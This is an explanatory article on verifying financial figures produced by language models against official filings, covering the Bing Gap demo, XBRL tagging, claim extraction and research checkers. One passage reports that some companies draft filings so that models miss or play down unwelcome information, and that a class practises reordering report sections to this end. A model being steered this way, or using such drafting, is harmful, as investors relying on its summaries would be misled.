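# Checking Financial Figures from Language Models Against Official Filings

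## What is checked, and against what

Checking a language model's financial figures means comparing the numbers in its text with those in filings, the documents that companies and investors must submit to a regulator or a stock exchange. A claim is one checkable statement containing a number, such as "operating expenses were $62.2 billion". The checker (a person or a program) must first work out whose expenses the claim refers to, for which year and under which accounting definition, and this is most of the difficulty. Investors already use ChatGPT, Claude and specialised tools to read filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Most research on checking the results dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses filings from the United States, so the forms and rules below are American unless noted.

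### The Bing demonstration of 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. A Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, asked it for the "key takeaways" from the latest quarterly results of Gap, the clothing company. The bot's answer included an adjusted operating margin (operating income as a share of sales) of 5.9%. In Gap's release from the previous November (Gap Inc., 2022), the adjusted margin is 3.9% and the unadjusted margin is 4.6%.

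Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, went through the answer line by line in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), a blog post archived by the AI Incident Database. Gordon (2023) reported his findings in the Fortune article *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* and included Microsoft's reply that it expected mistakes during the preview period.

| Measure, third quarter of fiscal 2022 | Bing | Gap, as reported | Gap, adjusted |
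|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% | none given |
| Gross margin | 37.4%, "adjusted" | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 480 basis points | 370 basis points |
| Operating margin | 5.9%, "adjusted" | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $0.42, "adjusted" | $0.77 | $0.71 |

In the gross margin row, Bing copied 37.4% correctly but attached it to the wrong measure. Gap published that number as its unadjusted gross margin. This is an error in the number's binding, which is what the number refers to: its company, accounting measure, period, unit and scope (how much of the business it covers).

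Brereton called Bing's 5.9% "completely made up", since it appears nowhere in the release. It may be, but simple arithmetic also produces it. Gap reported operating income of $186 million, which included a $53 million impairment charge and an $83 million gain on the sale of a building. Adding back the charge without removing the gain gives $239 million, or 5.9% of sales. Gap adjusted for both (186 + 53 − 83 = 156) and reported 3.9%. Bing's answer doesn't show whether Bing calculated the figure this way or the match is a coincidence.

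Brereton read the release carefully but also made one binding error. He objected that the merchandise margin had fallen by 480 basis points after adjustment, when 480 is the unadjusted figure and Bing's 370 is the adjusted one.

Bing's 2023 model is out of date. Current models rarely miscopy a number, but they still make binding errors, in which the digits or arithmetic are correct but the claim refers to the wrong thing. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White et al., 2026) audited three recent models and found that most of the claims that failed any check had errors of this kind.

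### GAAP and non-GAAP measures

The dispute over Gap's margins arises because 4.6% is its GAAP margin and 3.9% is its non-GAAP margin. GAAP, or generally accepted accounting principles, are the rules American companies follow when preparing their financial statements. A non-GAAP measure starts from the GAAP numbers and leaves out or adds items the company chooses, usually ones that management considers unrepresentative of the business.

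Gap Inc. warned in the same release that such measures "have no standardized meaning prescribed by GAAP" and may differ from similarly titled measures at other companies. A checker can therefore test an adjusted figure only against the company's own reconciliation, the table showing how the company got from the GAAP number to the adjusted one. A difference between two companies' adjusted margins may reflect how they define the measure as well as how their businesses performed.

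Some non-GAAP measures sound like ordinary lines in the accounts. Gap, for example, lists free cash flow as a non-GAAP measure and defines it as cash from operations less purchases of property and equipment. For the first three quarters, this was an outflow of $689 million, with $112 million used in operations and $577 million spent on property and equipment. Checking a claim about another company's free cash flow requires that company's formula.

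### The official documents

Annual and quarterly reports contain the full financial statements. In the United States, companies file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 10-K and Form 10-Q. An outside auditor examines the annual statements, but the quarterly ones are not fully audited. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed to let companies file half-yearly reports on a new Form 10-S instead of quarterly reports, which might leave some quarterly figures only in a press release. Some companies whose shares trade in the United States already do not file a 10-Q. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* lists foreign private issuers and investment companies as exceptions.

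Companies publish event disclosures when they have news to report. One example is Gap's earnings release of 17 November 2022. Companies typically publish earnings releases with or before the quarterly report. American companies send such news to the SEC on Form 8-K, as Gap did with its slides for the same quarter. In many other countries, companies publish the equivalent through a stock exchange's announcement service. These documents are often the only official source for adjusted figures and forecasts, so a checker that searched only 10-Ks and 10-Qs could not have checked much of Bing's answer.

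Regulators also require filings on subjects other than a company's results. Large investment managers list the shares they hold on Form 13F. Companies disclose what they pay their executives, and what they owe them in deferred pay, in the proxy statement sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. Zhu and colleagues drew 420 of their 540 test questions from these two subjects because the meaning of a number often depends on rules not printed beside it. The SEC also publishes its own documents, including enforcement releases about false accounts.

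### How XBRL describes a number

A person reading a 10-K works out what a number means from the row label, the column heading and the small print above the table. Software can read the same information from XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a tagging language that attaches a machine-readable meaning to each number. In the inline form the tags sit invisibly inside the document that people read. One tagged number, together with its description, is a fact. For the operating income in Gap's third quarter, a fact would look roughly like this:

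| Part of the fact | Content | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | OperatingIncomeLoss | which accounting measure |
| Company | Gap's SEC identifier | whose number |
| Period | the quarter ended 29 October 2022 | a span of time; a balance such as cash has a single date |
| Unit | US dollars | currency, shares, or dollars per share |
| Value | 186,000,000 | the printed "186" times its scale, one million |
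| Precision | nearest million | the exact figure lies between $185.5 and $186.5 million |
| Dimension | none | the number covers the whole company |

The scale is the multiplier for a table's printed digits. Precision matters when two filings round the same amount differently, or when a checker recomputes a ratio from rounded inputs.

Dimensions, which narrow a fact to part of the whole, such as one brand, region or class of share, are easy to overlook. Gap's net sales for the quarter were $4.04 billion, and those of its Old Navy brand were $2.1 billion. Both figures are net sales of the same company, for the same quarter and in the same currency. They differ only in the brand dimension, and software that drops it will report Old Navy's sales as Gap's.

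Concepts come from a taxonomy, a published list of names and definitions. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets GAAP, maintains the main American taxonomy and issues a new edition each year. XBRL US (2025) announced the 2026 edition in December. Different concepts can have similar names. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ExxonMobil, where debt due within a year was $4,955 million and the part of long-term debt due within a year was $4,892 million. One of the models they audited reported $4,892 million as the debt due within a year.

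When a company finds no concept that fits, it may define an extension tag. SEC staff call these custom tags and track their use, most recently in the SEC's *U.S. GAAP – XBRL Custom Tags Trend for 2022-2024*. An extension tag describes a company's figure precisely but can't be used to compare it with other companies' figures, since no other filer shares the definition. Automated checks often use the SEC's Company Facts service, which omits extension tags because it gathers only facts that use standard concepts and cover the whole company. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot errors in financial statements, started with 50 companies and dropped seven, mostly financial holding companies, because their filings used non-standard taxonomies or lacked key lines.

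XBRL can also record how numbers add up. A calculation relationship declares that one concept is the sum of others, each with a weight of +1 or −1:

total = w₁ × part₁ + w₂ × part₂ + …

An ordinary calculation relationship defines a total by adding and subtracting its parts. Gross profit, for instance, is revenue with weight +1 and cost of goods sold with weight −1. Software can then test whether the reported total matches the weighted sum of its parts, within rounding. The relationship cannot express a growth rate, because the parts must share the total's period and dimensions, or a margin, because it only adds and subtracts. *FinVerBench* screened its data with a more basic relation, that assets equal liabilities plus equity. It also used this relation to calculate total liabilities, as assets minus equity, where a company had no tag for them.

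Much of the official record has no XBRL tags. Form 13F tables are machine-readable but do not use XBRL, and the deferred-pay tables in proxy statements are ordinary text. Adjusted figures usually lack tags too, because tagging centres on the GAAP statements. Where tags do exist, some are wrong, because people at the companies choose them and make mistakes.

### How a model comes by a number

A model asked about a company's revenue may produce the figure from its training data. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked several models 197,011 questions of the form "What was the revenue of this company in that year?" without giving them any documents, and counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the correct figure. Llama-3-70B was right for 54% of companies in 2017 and for 6% in 1995. The models gave more right answers for large companies, but also more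 wrong figures, because they gave a number more often. Right answers increased much faster with company size than wrong ones did, so a figure for a large company was more likely to be correct than one for a small company.

Newer models have recalled figures more accurately, at least for prominent companies. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, asked for 126 annual revenue figures from 19 companies. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters came within 5% in 49% of attempts, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash did so in about 84%. The two studies used different companies, years and tolerances, so their results do not establish a trend. A 5% tolerance is also too loose for checking figures, because $59.2 billion and $65.3 billion would both pass as $62.2 billion. A recalled figure also comes without a source, and the company may have since corrected it.

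A model that is given the filing doesn't have to recall figures from memory, but it can make other errors. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models, which extracted numbers from 90 American filings and cited a page and a word-for-word quotation for each. Some wrong answers passed every automatic check. When the models answered in a single attempt without extended reasoning, 57% of these wrong answers were errors of scale or unit, and 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line. Both kinds of error can occur even when the quotation is genuine.

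The right passage may also never reach the model. When Zhu and colleagues tested their own search step, it retrieved everything needed for only 57% of the questions they could score. Bloomberg Government reports that some companies now draft filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago has students practise this in class. They may reorder a report's sections but not rewrite the content, and some models give less weight to text in the middle.

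A calculated figure may not appear anywhere in the filing, so searching the filing won't catch an error in it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which describes a system that detects and rewrites wrong financial claims, gives the example "Operating margin improved by 3.2 percentage points." Operating income was $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion in 2023, and $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion the year before. The margins are 23.1% and 22.0%, so the improvement was 1.1 points. The system caught the error but replaced 3.2 with 1.2, which is also wrong. Even correct arithmetic gives a wrong result if the inputs are wrong, as may have happened with the 5.9% for Gap.

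### The possible verdicts

A claim is supported if the record contains a fact with the same binding and the two values agree at the precision the claim states. For a derived figure, which is computed from reported numbers, the checker recomputes the value from the right inputs with the right formula and compares the result with the claim. A claim is contradicted if the record establishes the correct number and the claim gives a different one. Otherwise the claim cannot be decided, and a checker abstains when it reports this.

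Every one of these verdicts depends partly on binding, which is whether a number refers to what the claim says it does. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256. That number is in a Form 13F, but it is the holding of one firm in the group; the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A program that only searches the filing for "256" would accept the answer. To show which part of a claim is wrong, Zhu and colleagues give separate results for value (whether the digits and arithmetic match the source), binding, and support (whether the cited document is authoritative and backs both the value and the binding). The answer of 256 passes on value and fails on binding and support. The overall verdict is still "contradicted", but the reader can see from the separate results what to fix.

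Bing's answer also contained forecasts. It gave Gap's expected operating margin for the full year as about 7% and earnings per share as $1.60 to $1.75. The November release has no such guidance, so it cannot by itself show whether these figures are right. Brereton rightly concluded that Bing had either taken them from another document or invented them. Bing also wrote that Gap expected full-year sales growth in the low double digits. Both Brereton and Fortune contrasted this with Gap's expectation of a mid-single-digit fall, but Gap's forecast was for the fourth quarter alone. The full-year claim is hard to believe, but properly refuting it also requires the earlier quarters' sales.

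Missing figures need the same care. SEC rules let a company leave out a column of the deferred-pay table when it has nothing to report, so the correct answer for a missing column can be that the company reported no amount. Elsewhere, a missing figure may mean only that the search failed. Zhu and colleagues looked for 36 company-wide figures on deferred-pay plans and the insurance behind them, and found ten with their rules. They recorded the other 26 as "not found", because a missing tag does not prove that the company never disclosed the number.

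A checker can make two kinds of error. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, a system that tests claims against XBRL facts, use the term "false accept" for a checker passing an incorrect claim. A false reject occurs when a checker fails a correct claim, as Brereton did in objecting to the 370 basis points. Abstaining avoids both errors but leaves the question open.

### Agreement with a filing, and truth

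These verdicts concern agreement with a document, and the document may be wrong, either because the company made an honest mistake that it later corrects in a restatement or because it lied. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built *AuditFraudBench* from cases in the SEC's enforcement releases and, where they could, paired the original annual report with the corrected one. They point out that fraudulent figures are often internally consistent.

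Suppose a company books a $10 million sale that has not taken place. Under double-entry bookkeeping, ignoring tax and costs, the money it claims to be owed rises by $10 million, and so do its profit and equity. Assets still equal liabilities plus equity, and every subtotal still adds up. If a model repeats the inflated revenue, its figure will match the filing exactly. A checker can then correctly mark the claim "supported" but not "true", because the filing itself is wrong.

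The practical solution is to record each verdict as agreement or disagreement with a specific filing, such as the 10-K filed on a given day, based on the filings known at a given time, called the as-of date. If a correction appears later, the old verdict remains an accurate record of what the filing showed, and anyone relying on it can see that it needs rechecking.

An accurate figure can also appear in a misleading sentence. Liu and colleagues describe companies that credited revenue growth to customer demand when it came from booking sales too early or from easing payment terms. They tested whether GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models could recognise such explanations as misleading and identify the real driver, and the models struggled. Comparing figures can confirm that a company reported 12% growth, but it does not check the stated reason for that growth.

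## Turning generated text into claims that can be checked

A checker needs single claims, each with enough detail to locate the right fact in a filing, because it cannot look up a whole paragraph. Extraction produces these claims from the generated text, and its mistakes affect the verdict. The checker never tests a claim that extraction leaves out, and if extraction distorts a claim, the verdict is about something the model did not write.

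Suppose a model produces this summary:

> Apple's revenue rose 6.4% in fiscal 2025 to $416.2 billion. Its operating expenses grew faster than its revenue because it spent more on research and development.

The two sentences contain five claims. The figures below come from Apple's income statement, which *VeriFin* reproduces, and are in millions of dollars.

| Claim | Type | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
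| Revenue was $416.2 billion | reported value | look up revenue for fiscal 2025 | 416,161: supported |
| Revenue rose 6.4% | computed change | (416,161 − 391,035) ÷ 391,035 | 6.4%: supported |
| Operating expenses grew faster than revenue | comparison | (62,151 − 57,467) ÷ 57,467, against revenue growth | 8.2% against 6.4%: supported |
| Research and development spending rose | comparison | 34,550 against 31,370 | supported |
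| That rise is why expenses outgrew revenue | causal statement | no single figure settles it | see below |

Checking the causal claim takes more work. Apple's operating expenses consist of research and development, which grew 10.1%, and selling, general and administrative costs, which grew 5.8%. If research and development had grown only as fast as revenue, total operating expenses would have risen by 6.1%, more slowly than revenue, so the arithmetic supports the explanation.

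Few causal claims are this easy to check. If the summary had attributed the revenue growth to strong iPhone demand, a checker could only look for that explanation in Apple's report and record whether management gave it.

### Splitting the text

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that uses a language model to extract claims from text on any subject. Claimify first splits an answer into sentences and gives each one context by attaching the user's question and some neighbouring sentences. It then drops sentences with nothing verifiable and trims opinion from the rest. For example, it would keep only the revenue from "Apple had an impressive year, with revenue of $416.2 billion". Next it resolves ambiguous words, and finally it breaks each sentence into claims that make sense on their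 own.

The second Apple sentence names neither the company nor the year, so the extractor has to take both from the sentence before. Claimify puts such additions in brackets: "Operating expenses [of Apple] grew faster than revenue [in fiscal 2025]". A reviewer can then see which parts the model wrote and which parts the extractor inferred.

If Claimify cannot resolve an ambiguity from the context, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if other parts are clear. This is cautious, but it discards usable figures in financial text, where one sentence often holds several. A vague reference to "margins" would stop the checker from testing a clear revenue figure in the same sentence. It makes more sense to set aside only the unclear claim.

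How far to split a claim is partly a matter of judgement. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since a claim about a law in California could be split until one of the pieces is "California exists". *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and supporting software on 230 real financial requests. Its extraction prompt uses a workable rule, which is to split wherever one part could be right and the other wrong, and to allow only one value per claim. Under this rule, the Apple summary's statement about research spending becomes a separate claim. The comparison must stay whole, because "expenses grew" and "revenue grew" could both be true while the comparison was false.

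Extraction can add claims that the text doesn't support or miss details that should be checked. Metropolitansky and Larson measured both problems on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. About 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, and they covered 87.6% of the checkable details. VeriScore, an earlier method, did as well on the first measure but covered only 56.1% of the details. A checker built on VeriScore could therefore report excellent results while leaving much of the text unchecked. The methods all ran on GPT-4o and the answers covered general topics, so the percentages may differ for newer models or financial writing.

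### Recording what each claim refers to

Once the text is split, each claim needs a record. In *AgenticFinBench* the record holds the claim's wording and type, the company, the measure, the value, the unit and currency, the reporting period, any source the text cites, and the claim's position in the original answer. Every numerical claim must have a company, a measure and a value. The extractor leaves the other fields empty unless the answer gives those details.

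Leaving a field empty is useful when the text doesn't provide a value. If an extractor fills in a year that the text doesn't provide, the checker ends up testing the extractor's guess. The extractor can take a year from the previous sentence, since that is part of the text, but the record should still mark it as inferred.

Dropping a word such as "adjusted" can change whether a claim is correct. If an extractor had shortened Bing's wrong claim about Gap's "adjusted" gross margin to "gross margin, 37.4%", the claim would have become correct, and the checker would have passed it. The *AgenticFinBench* record has no separate field for scope or for whether a figure is adjusted, so the measure or the wording of the claim has to include those details. A checker for company accounts would work better with a separate field for each.

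Other systems record fewer details about each claim. *FinGround* extracts the value, unit, company and period of a numerical claim as separate fields but leaves the measure in the sentence. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) describes a prompt for extracting the company, measure, value and date, with a dictionary of financial measures to keep the names consistent.

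Some sentences should produce no claims. The *AgenticFinBench* prompt leaves out forecasts, opinions and recommendations because no record can yet show whether they are right. However, "Gap expects a full-year margin of about 7%" also states what Gap announced, which a checker can test against Gap's guidance. The list should include this as a claim about a source, separate from whether the forecast comes true.

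Zhou and colleagues also guard against mistakes in extraction. The model that audits the claims sees the full answer and can flag a claim that does not match its wording. Before a contradicted claim lowers an answer's score, another check compares the evidence with what the answer actually asserted. If the two do not conflict, the system withdraws the contradiction, and a claim that also lacked support in the agent's own records becomes undecided.

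### Sending each claim to the right check

Looking up revenue, recomputing a margin and confirming a job title are different tasks. *FinGround*, published in April 2026, sorts claims into six types so that each gets a suitable check. The last column of the table gives the system's F1 score for finding wrong claims. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were wrong with the share of wrong claims that were flagged, and a perfect score is 100.

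| Type | Example | Typical error | Check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | wrong value | match against the table cell | 88.1 |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | wrong period | extract and compare the period | 92.3 |
| Entity-attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | wrong role | match the name and role | 95.6 |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | wrong change | redo the arithmetic | 89.7 |
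| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | invented rule | look up the rule | 91.8 |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | wrong derived figure | rebuild the formula | 90.2 |

A matching model first pairs each claim with a passage or table cell. A second, smaller model then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a computational claim, the system picks one of 47 formulas, fetches the inputs from the filing's tables and recomputes the figure, allowing a difference of 0.5%. In the test set, 28.4% of computational claims were wrong, the highest rate for any type of claim, compared with 8.3% of regulatory claims.

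The six types overlap. Apple's 6.4% growth is a comparative claim in this scheme, although checking it takes a formula, as checking a margin does. Every numerical claim also has a period that could be wrong. The scheme has no type for causal statements, but *AgenticFinBench* does, along with types for reported numbers, derived numbers, events and statements about sources.

Whether claim types lead to different checks matters more than how many types there are. In *FinGround*, three types gave an overall F1 of 87.1, six gave 91.4 and ten gave 91.7, but the gain from six to ten was too small to distinguish from chance. In an early version with twelve types, human annotators disagreed too often about which type applied.

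The clearest evidence for typing is that *FinGround* produced more unsupported claims without it. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims in the final answers that the evidence contradicts or cannot confirm, rose from 4.9% to 11.7% on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about SEC filings. The rate also roughly doubled on two larger question sets, from 3.6% to 7.2% on FinQA and from 3.8% to 8.1% on TAT-QA. The share of questions answered correctly fell by only 1.6 percentage points on FinanceBench and by less on the others, so typing mainly improved the claims around the main answer.

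A checker can also look good simply because it finds better evidence. To rule this out, Guo, Wu and Yiu gave three competing systems the same retrieved passages as *FinGround* and compared them on FinQA. The competitors' hallucination rates fell from 18.6–23.8% to 11.3–14.9%, but *FinGround*'s rate was 3.6%, 68% to 76% lower than theirs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because *FinGround* also rewrites or removes the claims it flags, while one competitor, GPT-4o, had no such step. The result is good evidence for adding a check and a repair step, but the test without types is better evidence about typing.

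### Where FinGround fails

Hedged language caused 52% of *FinGround*'s false rejects. Some hedges were approximate, such as "roughly", and others were speculative, such as "may" in a company's account of its risks. Extraction should handle the two differently. "Roughly $62 billion" is a fair description of Apple's $62,151 million in operating expenses, so the record should keep "roughly" and the checker should allow for it. A sentence about what may happen usually contains no fact to check. Another 31% of false rejects involved restated figures, where the evidence contained both the old number and the new one.

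The system also misses some errors that are close to the truth. It caught only 71.4% of 50 wrong claims whose values were within 5% of the correct one. For Apple's revenue, that range would include a claim of $400 billion, which is wrong by $16 billion. *FinGround* attributes many of these misses to the matching model, which rates how well a passage fits a claim and can accept a similar number as a match. Subtracting one number from the other would show the difference. Adding a numerical threshold caught 89% of these close errors, but it raised the rate of false rejects by 8.3 percentage points.

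Most of this evidence comes from older models. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 generated the test answers, and the small checking model is a version of Llama-3-8B trained on GPT-4o's labels. The checking model's F1 fell from 91.4 to about 88 on text from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models tend to make different errors, so the scores may not apply to their text.

*FinGround* also had a four-week trial with 24 analysts at one financial firm. Twenty of them rated it at least four out of five for acceptability, and they particularly liked explanations that put the claimed figure beside the one in the source. The analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, more than half of them in computed figures. The trial had no comparison group, and the 27 errors don't include any that the analysts also missed.

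### Claims with missing information

Unstated periods accounted for 19% of the errors *FinGround* missed. The text gave a number without the period it applied to, so the system could not match it to the right evidence. The company, measure or scope can also be missing, and the question that prompted the answer was often already vague.

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B on questions about Indian mutual funds, with figures supplied by a lookup tool. When the tool returned a single, vaguely named figure that was not the quantity in the question, the models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126. When it returned all the candidate figures with clear labels, they gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 to the same questions.

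One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned a field called "growth" with the value 84,955. This was the change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market gains. GPT-4.1 reported it as a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), almost three times the true figure of 29,329 crore.

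The two conditions differ in more than labelling. The single figure was never the right one, so a model could avoid error only by noticing the mismatch. Yadav and colleagues therefore also gave three small models the single figure under an accurate name. The models mislabelled it 10 times in 54, down from 42, when the name showed that it belonged to a different company, fund, plan or method. The accurate name barely helped when the figure was closely related to the right one, as asset growth is to net inflow (57 times in 72, down from 59).

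Not all newer models did better. In the original test, GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong 38 times in 126 and usually pointed out the problem or asked a question, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong 99 times. The study used illustrative fund figures and deliberately difficult questions, so it does not show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

Labels also help a checker. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the earlier answers without telling it what the user had meant. It identified 23 of 44 mislabelled figures when given only the data, and 40 when also given a description of what each field measured. It still passed 42 of 52 answers based on one unstated reading of a vague question, since each was correct under that reading.

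### One revenue question, five answers

The labels in XBRL data help only if the reader knows which one to choose. Björn Fastabend, who runs XBRL data collection at the German financial regulator BaFin, discovered this with a tool he built in his spare time. His personal opinion piece for XBRL International, *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Fastabend, 2026), describes how the tool let a language model query three years of SEC data for 100 large companies. He asked it five times whether any companies had higher revenue but lower net income in 2024, and got five different answers.

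All the figures in the model's answers were in the database, but the SEC taxonomy contained about 80 concepts related to revenue, and the model chose among them differently each time. Fastabend then added a program that selected a concept before the model ran its query. After that, repeating a question produced the same answer. He doesn't claim that the answer was right, and a program that always picked the wrong concept would be just as consistent.

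*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok et al., 2026) tested whether models notice when a question has more than one answer. One question is about Meta's operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. The five models in the full test answered between 90% and 95% of the 173 questions correctly when they were given the intended meaning, but the best model answered 28.9% correctly when it had to find out the meaning by asking a simulated user.

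The low score is partly due to the benchmark's design. The researchers removed questions for which a model could easily guess the intended meaning, and people scored only 30% on a sample of 50 questions. The benchmark also makes some odd assumptions, such as treating the segment figure as the one a non-expert would expect for Meta. Even so, the models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but then failed to use the reply.

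People overlook ambiguity too. When Wang and colleagues showed five annotators the questions and the relevant passages, the annotators reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. Someone writing a checker's reference answers may therefore build in one meaning without realising it. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a test of matching numbers to concepts under the international accounting standards (IFRS), lets its experts mark a match as ambiguous rather than forcing them to choose.

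### When to ask, assume or abstain

A missing detail matters only if it could change the verdict. Yadav and colleagues found five defensible annual returns for one Indian fund, HDFC Flexi Cap, ranging from 13.66% to 15.67% depending on the version of the fund, the period and how the investor paid in. All five support a claim that the fund returned more than 13% a year, but only one supports a claim of 14.72%, so to check that figure the checker needs to know which return the claim refers to.

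The context often supplies details missing from a claim. If the user asked about the version of the fund sold without a distributor, or the heading above a figure is "third quarter", the checker should use that information and mark it as inferred.

If the context doesn't make the meaning clear but there is a firm convention, the checker should follow the convention and state it in the verdict. For example, a company's revenue normally means the revenue of the whole company. In another *FinInteract* item, General Electric's total revenue is $67.95 billion. The company recognised $26.79 billion of this at a single point in time, as with the sale of a product, and the rest over a period. The checker should reject a claim that General Electric's revenue was $26.79 billion and explain that this figure includes only the revenue recognised at a single point in time. The writer can then correct either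 the number or the description.

The checker must choose which concept a claim refers to before it compares values. With about 80 revenue concepts, a program that searched for any concept matching the claimed number would pass many wrong claims. It would have marked General Electric's partial figure as correct.

Asking for clarification is appropriate when the possible meanings lead to different verdicts, no convention decides between them, and the person who knows the answer is available. But it can also reduce the number of correct answers. Yadav and colleagues instructed one small model to compare the user's question with the meaning of each data field before answering. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but it responded with a clarifying question 33 times instead of once, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even with clearly labelled data, it responded with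 a question in 21 of 53 cases. Wang and colleagues found that requiring four questions before GPT-5 answered cut its accuracy from 20.2% to 1.5%.

A checker working through a finished report often cannot ask anyone what a claim means. If the claim is still ambiguous and the ambiguity would change the verdict, the checker should abstain and name the missing detail, such as "does not say which version of the fund", so that someone can add it and run the check again. *VeriFin* abstains when it cannot establish the facts or the formula, and reports which requirement it could not meet.

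## Choosing and reading the official record

Once a claim's company, measure and period are known, the checker needs a document to test it against. A company's results usually appear in its annual or quarterly report, sometimes in an amendment to that report, and also in the earnings release, a slide presentation and various data websites. These sources can give different numbers for what looks like the same measure, so the checker should choose one by a fixed rule before comparing any of them with the claim.

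### An order of authority

For American companies, this order works for most claims:

| Rank | Source | Why it has this rank | Claims for which it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amended report (10-K/A or 10-Q/A) | the company's formal correction | any figure the amendment replaces |
| 2 | Annual or quarterly report (10-K or 10-Q) | full statements, certified by the company's top officers | all other GAAP figures |
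| 3 | Earnings release | from the company, but earlier and less complete | adjusted figures, forecasts, results not yet in a report |
| 4 | Investor presentation | from the company, but rounded and selective | targets and operating figures found nowhere else |
| 5 | Data website | a copy, sometimes under the site's own definitions | share prices and analysts' forecasts |

The ranking applies only when documents report the same measure. Gap's quarterly report ranks above its earnings release, but the release is the right record for a claim about adjusted operating margin, because the unadjusted margin in the quarterly report can't refute it.

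An amendment takes precedence over the original report only for the parts it replaces. Companies often file a 10-K/A just to add the section on directors and executive pay, which doesn't affect revenue. Other amendments correct only the XBRL tags; the law firm BCLP notes that a company can fix faulty tagging by amending the report. A checker that always opens the newest document may therefore search for revenue in an amendment with no financial statements. The as-of date determines whether an amendment should count against a claim written before the amendment came out.

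The report is more authoritative than the release partly because it comes later. Suppose a company announces net income of $500 million for the year and then, before filing its 10-K, pays $30 million to settle a lawsuit over something that happened during that year. Accounting rules can require it to count the settlement as an expense for that year. The 10-K would then show $470 million (ignoring tax), while the release on the company's website would still show $500 million.

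The release also has a weaker legal standing. Companies usually "furnish" it (Deloitte's word) to the SEC on Form 8-K rather than file it, which exposes them to less liability for false statements. The release is still the best record available until the report comes out. A checker can use it, name it in the verdict and repeat the check when the report arrives. Even then, the release remains the first record to consult for claims about the announcement itself, such as "Gap announced in November that sales had risen 2%".

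Slides tend to round figures and often put the reconciliation in an appendix or leave it out. When an adjusted figure appears in both the release and the slides, the one in the release is easier to verify. The slides matter most for information the accounts don't cover, such as a target for new stores.

Data websites vary in quality. *FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors such as Bloomberg and Wind rely heavily on manual extraction and expert checks, which makes their data accurate but expensive. Even a careful vendor may define a measure differently from the company. For example, it might move a restructuring charge out of operating expenses to make companies comparable, and its "operating income" will then differ from the company's even with no copying error. A data site is a good way to find the right filing, but the figure should be judged against the filing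 itself.

Naming the right sources in the prompt may also help a model answer correctly. In September 2025 Hudson Labs, which sells a financial research tool, tested GPT-5 on 25 questions covering several periods and gave no credit for an answer with any error or omission. GPT-5 got 17 right when the prompt specified which sources to use and 1 right when it didn't. The test was small and Hudson Labs was comparing GPT-5 with its own product, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the gap is large.

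### What companies must file and tag in late 2026

American public companies still have to report quarterly. A plan to let them report every six months remained a proposal in late November, when accounting professors criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

The tagging rules cover 10-Ks and 10-Qs thoroughly but barely cover the earnings release. Companies must tag the cover page and financial statements in every such report, including footnotes and schedules, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*. They must also tag each amount in a footnote separately, including percentages, as BCLP explains.

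Companies must tag the cover page of Form 8-K, whatever news the form contains, according to staff guidance from the SEC (2019). The rule, eCFR's *Cover Page XBRL Data Tagging*, still covers the form as of August 2026. Beyond the cover page, only certain revised financial statements need tags. Software that searches for tagged facts can therefore find the 8-K that carries an earnings release, with the company's name and the date, but it has to read the text or the table to find the adjusted margin.

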